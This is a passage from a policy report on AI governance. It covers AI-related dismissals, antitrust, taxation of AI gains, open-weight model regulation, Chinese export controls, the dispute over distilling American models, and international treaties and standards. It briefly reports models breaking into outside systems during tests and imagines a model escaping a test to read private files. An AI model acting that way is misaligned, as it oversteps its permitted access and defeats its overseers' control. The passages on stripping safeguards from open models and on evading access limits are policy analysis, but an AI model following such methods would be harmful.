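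SB 947 gives individual workers more protection by barring employers from dismissing them based on a system's output that a manager cannot confirm from personnel records, witness interviews or other evidence. It doesn't stop employers from replacing the same workers with AI. A broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

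Evidence on jobs is still mixed. In 2025, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies used data from before 2026, and AI agents have become more capable since then, so the effects could be larger now.

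Layoff notices are a poor way to detect the pattern the Stanford study found. A company that stops hiring junior programmers has not laid anyone off, so it has nothing to report in New York or California. Regular hiring data by age and occupation would be more useful.

Other countries have policies that can help workers displaced for any reason. Singapore gives citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 for approved courses, and pays some of those who study full time up to S$3,000 a month. Some evidence suggests that retraining helps. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that Americans who received it after losing work to imports earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end. Workers replaced by AI may do worse if it also spreads into the jobs they train for.

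China's ordinary labour law can restrict dismissals when companies adopt AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company dismissed a map-data worker after adopting AI. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances. They expected employers to consider retraining or reassigning workers. Such protection gives workers time to adapt, but it may make companies more reluctant to hire.

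More ambitious measures remain proposals. In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed quarterly federal reports on AI-related job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that automate work.

### Market power from chips to chatbots

Competition affects workers as well as customers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI causes a "double harm" by lowering wages for displaced workers and raising the price of AI. People may therefore lose income without getting cheaper services in return.

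A company can gain this power by controlling the chips needed for training, the cloud services that rent out those chips, the models, or the apps and websites people use to reach the models. Competition authorities worry most when a company uses control of one of these to gain an advantage in another.

An American court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data. *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because generative AI companies such as OpenAI might now compete with Google.

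The growth of ChatGPT gives that prediction some support, since many people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into Google. But Google can put its own AI answers at the top of its search results. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026), publishers say that Google should not be able to use its control over their audience to obtain content for AI. Publishers that depend on Google search for readers have little power to bargain over copyright.

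Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for nearly $13 billion raises similar concerns about chips and distribution. Nvidia makes many of the chips that AI developers use, and its CUDA software ties their programs to its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* reports that the US Justice Department has asked how the deal would affect Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia has promised that the site will continue to support other companies' chips, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

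A promise of neutrality may be hard to enforce, because Nvidia could keep rival chips available on the site but make its own chips work better or appear first. The argument for approving the deal is that Nvidia benefits from a busy site with many models, since more use of models means more demand for chips. Regulators will have to judge whether that incentive is stronger than Nvidia's incentive to favour its own products.

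The EU may not be able to review the deal in the ordinary way. A merger normally qualifies for review only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million worldwide. When Nvidia bought a small Israeli company, Run:ai, Italy used national powers to refer the purchase to the European Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. A decision for Nvidia would make it harder for the Commission to examine purchases of AI companies that are important despite low sales.

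The European Commission has imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI, which concerns rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp. Interim measures are useful in a fast-moving market because a rival may go out of business before a full case ends. The United Kingdom's competition authority has resolved its cloud-market investigation and opened an inquiry into Microsoft's software licences, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update*.

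Competition law can also conflict with efforts to make AI safer. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so they can slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating a slowdown, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A narrow exemption for sharing safety information would be easier to defend than one that let competitors agree on when to release products.

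### Who keeps the gains?

A government could tax the profits from AI and use the money to support people who lose work. The usual objection is that companies and capital can move. If one country taxes AI profits heavily, a company can assign its models and patents to a subsidiary in a lower-tax country and report the profits there. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Governments that fear losing investment may lower their own rates in response.

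To limit this competition, more than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the agreement's main cross-border rules. Countries can still impose a minimum tax on profits reported within their own borders, but this raises little revenue from an American AI company that reports almost no profit there.

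Companies cannot escape taxes and employment rules by moving as easily as critics suggest. A developer can move a patent on paper, but it cannot easily move a finished data centre. It also cannot move its customers, so a government can tax sales to people in its territory wherever the seller is based. Hospitals, shops and other businesses that must stay near the people they serve cannot easily escape employment rules either. A duty to explain layoffs costs too little to drive many companies out of California.

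Pressure from a developer's home government may be a greater obstacle. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which would have applied to large technology companies' Canadian revenue. The companies had not left the country, but President Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax. The United States has more freedom to tax developers because many of the leading ones and their shareholders are there, although it would still face domestic opposition.

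Countries without a leading developer also have to consider what AI costs. Suppose the Kenyan advertising agency replaces illustrators who together earn $100,000 a year and pay $20,000 of it in income tax. Kenya taxes company profits at 30% and taxes some foreign digital companies at about 3% of their Kenyan sales. The table compares a cheap AI service with an expensive one, assuming the agency keeps its savings as profit.

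| | Cheap service | Expensive service |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee paid to the foreign developer | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Agency's saving | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Kenyan tax on the saving | $21,000 | $3,000 |
| Kenyan tax on the developer's sales | $900 | $2,700 |
| Total tax | $21,900 | $5,700 |

With the cheap service, Kenya collects slightly more than the income tax it loses and could use the money to support the illustrators, but it loses most of that revenue with the expensive one because the gains go to the developer. The first result is optimistic because real companies also avoid tax and pass savings on to customers. Still, a country in Kenya's position may gain more from competition that keeps AI cheap than from a higher tax on foreign developers.

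A country that collects enough tax still has to decide how to share it. The broadest proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, so the payments did not make most of them stop working. The bigger difficulty is that paying every American adult that amount would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of federal spending in 2025.

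## Open-weight models and the limits of national law

Most rules on generative AI are written for models that a company runs and can change or switch off. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. No company sees all the requests either, so misuse that would stand out on a developer's own servers may go unnoticed.

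Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Most people who want the full model will therefore rent servers or buy access from a company that has them, and a government can regulate that company. Many smaller open models, however, run on an ordinary computer.

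### How close open models are, and who uses them

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models reach comparable results on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap on its general capabilities index at about three months. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that keeping a dangerous capability inside closed models delays its spread by only months.

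Many of the leading open models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face are derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest such group on the site. According to longform.social, which cites the same paper, Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025.

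Governments in rich countries have also funded models built on Chinese open-weight models. Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some state funding, uses DeepSeek's V3, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

These numbers are only a rough guide to worldwide use, because one downloaded copy may serve a million people or sit unused, and nobody can count use on private machines.

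### Five duties under two kinds of release

Suppose the American developer in the earlier example publishes the weights of its image model. The Brazilian start-up runs one copy for its editing tool, and an anonymous user runs another at home. The table compares how five ordinary duties would work for each copy and for a closed model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model run by the start-up | Open model run at home |
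|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer or the service can register | The start-up can register its service | Nobody registers |
| Labelling | The service marks each picture | The start-up can mark each picture | The user can often switch marking off |
| Monitoring | The developer can see requests | The start-up can see requests, but the developer cannot | Only the user sees them |
| Incident reporting | The developer can detect and report misuse | The start-up can report, but the developer may never hear | A report depends on victims, police or researchers |
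| Withdrawal | The developer can stop all use | A regulator can order the start-up to stop | The copy keeps working |

Registration still works when it applies to public services, as in China, because a business with customers is easy to find. Registering models is harder once their weights are public. The developer can file documents before release, but nobody could keep a useful register of 100,000 derivatives, most of them made by people the developer does not know.

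A developer can train a watermark into a model's weights so that the mark does not depend on separate software, though a determined user may still be able to weaken it with more training. The Kenyan agency's labelling duty would not change, because it applies to what the agency publishes, wherever the model runs.

Open weights weaken monitoring most. A start-up hosting an open-weight model could notice a customer trying to undress people in photographs and close the account, but it would not know that the same person had already tried this on five other services. The developer of a closed model might have seen those attempts. Open weights also weaken incident reporting, because a developer can report only the harm it learns about. If German police find a fake portrait on somebody's computer, they may not be able to tell which model made it.

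Anthropic disabled both models worldwide in response to the June order, which shows how completely a closed model can be withdrawn. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The EU's power to recall a model is similarly limited, because the European Commission could have the official download removed and pursue known businesses, but home users would keep their working copies. Developers can also publish a version with safety fixes, but they cannot make anyone install it.

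### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act exempts an open-source model from the two documentation duties only if the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. In the Commission's view, a licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or restricts companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's Llama licences seem not to qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

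The exemption is based partly on the idea that outsiders can examine an open model. But they cannot read its training data from the weights, so the duties to respect copyright and summarise the training content still apply.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the model in the earlier example, trained with 5×10^25 operations, would have the full set of EU duties even if it published the weights. Some of these duties fit open models badly. For example, protecting weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them.

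Under EU rules, someone who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it would rarely have a model developer's duties. The Commission's threshold for treating a person who modifies a model as its developer is a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards usually takes far less. Other laws may apply to what the model is for, but the EU still depends heavily on the original developer to consider, before release, what other people could do with the weights.

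California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a frontier developer must publish its release report when it publishes the weights. The law does not require developers to keep control of a model after release, and it does not prohibit them from publishing a model they consider dangerous unless their own safety framework rules that out.

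### China's support for open models, and its conditions

China's filing rules apply to services for the public in the mainland, so publishing weights alone does not seem to require a filing. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source". But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Xi's next demand in that speech was for security and control, and that the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

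Export law may impose a more serious restriction. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies have had to register exports of all 40 since that day, although the list is not final.

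China's draft export controls would restrict the weights and source code of the most capable models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists thresholds of 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. Press accounts differ on whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", which Chinese law links to national security and public safety. Shivam treats such models as a separate category, while The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the thresholds as applying only to them. If The Straits Times' reading is correct, the restrictions would cover far fewer models.

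China's Commerce Ministry says its proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public, and it promises automatic licences for some open-source work, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded. It is less help to the next large model, which won't be public until its developer releases it. If the ministry treats that first release as an export, automatic licensing could make approval a formality, or officials could use the licensing procedure to decide which models the rest of the world receives.

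Shivam reports that the restrictions would not cover apps and APIs, so foreigners could keep using many Chinese models through them. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The public consultation on the restrictions ended on 15 November, and they were still a proposal that month.

Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep some models closed, so the draft may not explain every decision. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that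 it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

### American support and the pressure for bans

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that start-ups and universities would not depend on a few closed providers. By summer 2026, officials were debating whether to keep Chinese models out. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked earlier attempts, but some of them had left the administration by July 2026.

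As of October, Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes technical defences by American companies and bans on government purchases. The White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Just Security criticised a separate proposal to restrict open releases by American developers as coercion without a positive strategy.

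Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that a national ban on downloadable models could be nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true for individuals, but a ban would work better against banks, cloud companies and government contractors, which have auditors and a lot to lose. These businesses are also among the users least likely to use a model to attack a hospital, so a ban would reduce the number of lawful users much faster than the number of criminals.

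Just Security proposes testing all models, Chinese or American, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and letting companies offer only those that pass. This is fairer than judging a model by its country of origin, and it would give foreign developers a way to enter the market. But if a model was released before it was tested and then failed, copies would remain on private computers.

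### The dispute over copying through outputs

Chinese open models are now part of a wider argument about how their developers caught up. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers to many requests, so it does not require access to the stronger model's weights.

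The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* describes the alleged conduct, which includes sending requests through several channels to get around access limits and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*.

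China denied the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to its own scientific strength. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had itself accused American firms of training on Chinese models' outputs (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

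The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but object to companies using it to extract restricted capabilities. China's general defence of distillation does not address the claim that companies evaded access limits. Its flat denial is hard for outsiders to assess without the account records.

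The American companies also have a weak legal position. Breaking a website's terms is mainly a contract issue, and a California court would have difficulty enforcing a contract against a company in Hangzhou. Copyright may not help much either, because model-generated text without a human author often has no copyright under US law. Objecting is also awkward for American developers when they defend their own training on books without permission, although a novelist's published book differs from a competitor's restricted service.

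Republicans in Congress have proposed sanctions. A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify offending companies and consider blacklisting them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic has added technical protections, including limits on users' ability to alter a conversation's history.

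Copying matters for safety rules because it can transfer a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned of this in April, in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A developer could follow SB 53 and still find some of its model's skills in an open model that never went through the same tests.

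### Scrutiny, competition and independence

Open weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. They can test it repeatedly, study its internal workings, and publish results the developer dislikes. The developer of a closed model can change the version without notice or revoke an unwelcome tester's access. Open weights therefore mean the public does not have to rely entirely on the developer's word, although researchers may not look for the right faults.

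Companies also benefit from open models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that anyone can build and sell specialised software around an open model, whereas the provider of a closed one will make only a limited number of such products. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which lowered costs and gave engineers a shared base of knowledge. The Decoder notes that many of the letter's supporters sell access to open models or want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check the claimed benefits against other sources, though they do not make the argument wrong.

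The case for open-weight models may be strongest in countries that depend on foreign developers. If a Kenyan hospital runs its Swahili service on a downloaded open model, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off with an order like the one in June. The hospital is protected because a released model cannot be recalled, which is also what frustrates regulators. Its staff could also train the model on local medical language and keep patients' data in the building.

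This independence has limits, because the hospital needs servers, electricity and skilled staff, and its copy will fall behind if new weights stop arriving. A Chinese model may also answer political questions in ways that suit Chinese censors. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese open models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so a system that governs only Western developers would not cover them. Still, a government with little money and no frontier developer may benefit more from a somewhat older model that nobody can take away than from a better one offered on uncertain terms.

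### Cheap models in the hands of attackers

The case for limiting open-weight models rests on severe misuse, and evidence of their misuse in cyberattacks is growing. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These attacks are faster and more thorough than attacks by humans, and they cost little to run at scale. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes a separate report in which the agency said Russian hackers were retraining open models for their own purposes.

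The NCSC also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now, defenders can also detect most of these attacks easily because they create so much traffic.

Other reports show both real harm and a good deal of exaggeration. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Positive Technologies and ITMO studied leaked code from a dark-web service that sold "unrestricted" hacking AI. The AI was an ordinary open model from Mistral that mostly summarised public articles, and only about 200 of the service's 4,000 registered users had paid.

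### How much does one release add?

Supporters of open models often ask regulators to judge "marginal risk", meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that an assessor identify a threat, examine the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainty. They found that research at the time was insufficient to measure the added risk properly. The US Commerce Department used the same idea that year when it recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

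This standard helps rule out some bad arguments, since banning a model achieves little if it only repeats instructions found in any library. By the same standard, the NCSC's findings don't establish how much difference open models made, because some attackers were using illegally resold access to closed models. Without open models, some attackers would have switched to those resellers, while others would have paid more or lost their accounts. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many attacks would not have happened.

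The findings also show that a model can add to risk without giving attackers a new ability, for example by letting them try known methods on far more targets with the same resources.

A bigger weakness is the choice of baseline. If each new model is compared with the open models already available, every release may look harmless. If ten releases in a row each raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, none would seem decisive, but together they would raise it by about 63%. SB 53 partly avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot use the exclusion just because another company's model already provides the same information.

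Regulators also tend to get the most evidence of misuse after a model's release, when they can no longer reverse it. For most harms this is tolerable, because the damage is limited and society can adapt. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, proof might come only with an attack. A sensible version of the standard would therefore require good evidence before restricting ordinary models, but put the burden of proof on the developer when tests suggest that a model could help cause mass deaths. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

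### Staged release and duties on hosts

A developer can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. It might first let outside experts test it, then give defenders access, then offer a monitored service, and publish the weights only if nothing serious has appeared. Every step except the last is reversible. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August.

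Staged release suits hacking risks because people can repair software. If open models trail closed ones by 5 to 13 months on hacking tasks, defenders with early access to the closed models have about that long to find and fix the flaws. They will not fix them all, since many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Delay is less useful against biological weapons because human vulnerability to disease cannot be repaired like software, although governments could use the time to improve vaccines and screening. Staged release also fails if a less careful competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

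Regulators could also act through the sites that store and distribute models. They could require a site like Hugging Face to identify the publishers of the most capable models, show the models' safety documents, and remove models whose main purpose is illegal, such as making child sexual abuse images. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Cloud companies could have similar duties for the largest models, which few criminals can run at home. These companies would know who rented the servers, but routinely inspecting what customers do on them would expose hospitals' and companies' private data.

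Hosting duties would deter casual misusers more than determined criminals, who can get the model file from a site in another country or from each other. They could also harm research if a site deleted every modified model as a precaution, because some researchers remove safeguards to study them. A narrow rule on clearly illegal models, with a right of appeal and controlled access for researchers, would avoid much of that harm. The rule would work much better if sites in other countries removed the same models, but American and Chinese authorities would first have to agree on what sites should remove.

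## Shared principles, treaty law and technical standards

Governments have already agreed in writing on a good deal about AI, but little of it is specific enough for a website to use in deciding which models to delete. Some of the agreements are principles that nobody can enforce, and one is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it. There are also technical standards, which describe how an organisation should manage AI in practice.

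### Principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Five principles for the organisations that develop and run AI systems cover human well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments on what to support, such as research and skills.

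*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other countries and the EU have adopted the OECD's AI principles. China has not, but in June 2019 it and the other G20 governments endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. A government that adopts the principles makes a political promise and faces no penalty for breaking it.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has a wider membership than the OECD, and its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI applies to all 194 members, including China, India and nearly all of Africa. In places it is more direct than the OECD text. For example, it rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. China accepted that wording while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems, which suggests that the Recommendation constrains states only weakly. The United States is due to leave UNESCO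 at the end of December 2026.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list two practical tools that accompany UNESCO's Recommendation, one for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI and one for assessing the ethical impact of a particular system. A government with few specialists may get more from these tools than from the principles themselves.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, recommends eleven actions directly to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The actions include testing systems before release, reporting their capabilities and limits, and protecting model weights.

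### Who reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD responded with a public questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The original version had seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and information security;
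- publishing information about advanced systems;
- internal governance and handling of incidents;
- labelling and tracing AI content;
- research on safety;
- wider benefits to society.

Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Of the 2026 reports, ten came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI may take part. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea reported in both years. No Chinese organisation has filed a report, and neither has France's Mistral AI.

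The OECD does not review or verify reports before it publishes them, and it warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. The scheme has no enforceable rule against false answers in a report, although a consumer-protection authority might treat one as deception.

The reports still have some use. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that preparing them had value for companies internally and externally. The OECD's review of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). But that finding is based on what the organisations chose to write about themselves. A regulator in Kenya could read OpenAI's report for free, but would have no right to ask for the test results behind it.

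### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty requires each party to protect the human rights it already recognises when people develop and use AI, but it creates no new rights.

Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must have measures to:

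- document AI systems that can significantly affect human rights, in enough detail for affected people to challenge decisions;
- let those people complain to a competent authority;
- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
- consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium;
- oversee compliance through an independent body with adequate powers and resources.

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on its work under the treaty within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. It is not a court and cannot impose penalties, so each state is responsible for enforcing the treaty at home.

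### Private companies, national security and research

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those companies create. Each party must declare which option it has chosen.

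The second option is very loose. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), voluntary measures may be enough, so a state could meet a binding duty by encouraging developers to follow a voluntary code.

The compromise came mainly from the United States. Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, reports that American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had not regulated private ones. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, but settled for the duty to declare. Campaigners such as AlgorithmWatch replied that most of the danger comes from companies and that leaving them out could make the law merely symbolic.

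The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services, but the Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree. The final text excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law.

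The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU's AI Act has no qualification as clear as this. If a model broke out of a test and read strangers' private files, a government would struggle to argue that the treaty's research exemption still applied.

### Signatures, ratifications and absent regions

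The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. LexBlog explains that five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and that it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member countries. Even if all four arrived in December, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

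Fifteen members of the Council of Europe have signed the treaty individually, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states. The other signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies. The EU and Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them, in the EU's case through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

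Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signing already obliges states to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It also reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing, whereas ratification may require a vote in parliament and would bring the Conference of the Parties into operation. Some governments may not want a foreign forum developing shared expectations for an industry they now treat as a matter of national security.

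GPPi (2026), a think tank in Berlin, considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators may therefore have weakened the rules on companies to win over a country that is unlikely to join. They did gain signatures from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had wanted the same flexibility, but none of the three has ratified either.

Much of the world did not help write the treaty. Eleven countries from outside the Council took part in the talks, and Schwab and colleagues note that none was in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. China, India and Russia were also absent, and China has since backed a separate treaty to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Germany is the only country in the earlier advertisement example covered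 by a ratification, through the EU. Brazil and Kenya were not at the talks and can be invited to join only once the treaty is in force.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, from the size of a shipping container to the management of a laboratory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, nominate experts, many of whom work for companies. The experts negotiate drafts, and the national bodies then comment and vote, a process that often takes about three years. Small companies, campaign groups and poorer countries can seldom spare people for that long, so large companies tend to have more influence.

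The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. Certification covers the organisation's procedures, not the behaviour of a particular model. Anthropic, for example, announced its certification in January 2025, and its models broke into outside systems during tests the following year.

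ISO standards are voluntary, but other rules or agreements can give them force. A hospital can write one into a contract, so that a supplier who departs from the standard breaches the contract. A legislature can also reward compliance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. China's recommended testing standard gets its force from the filing procedure it supports.

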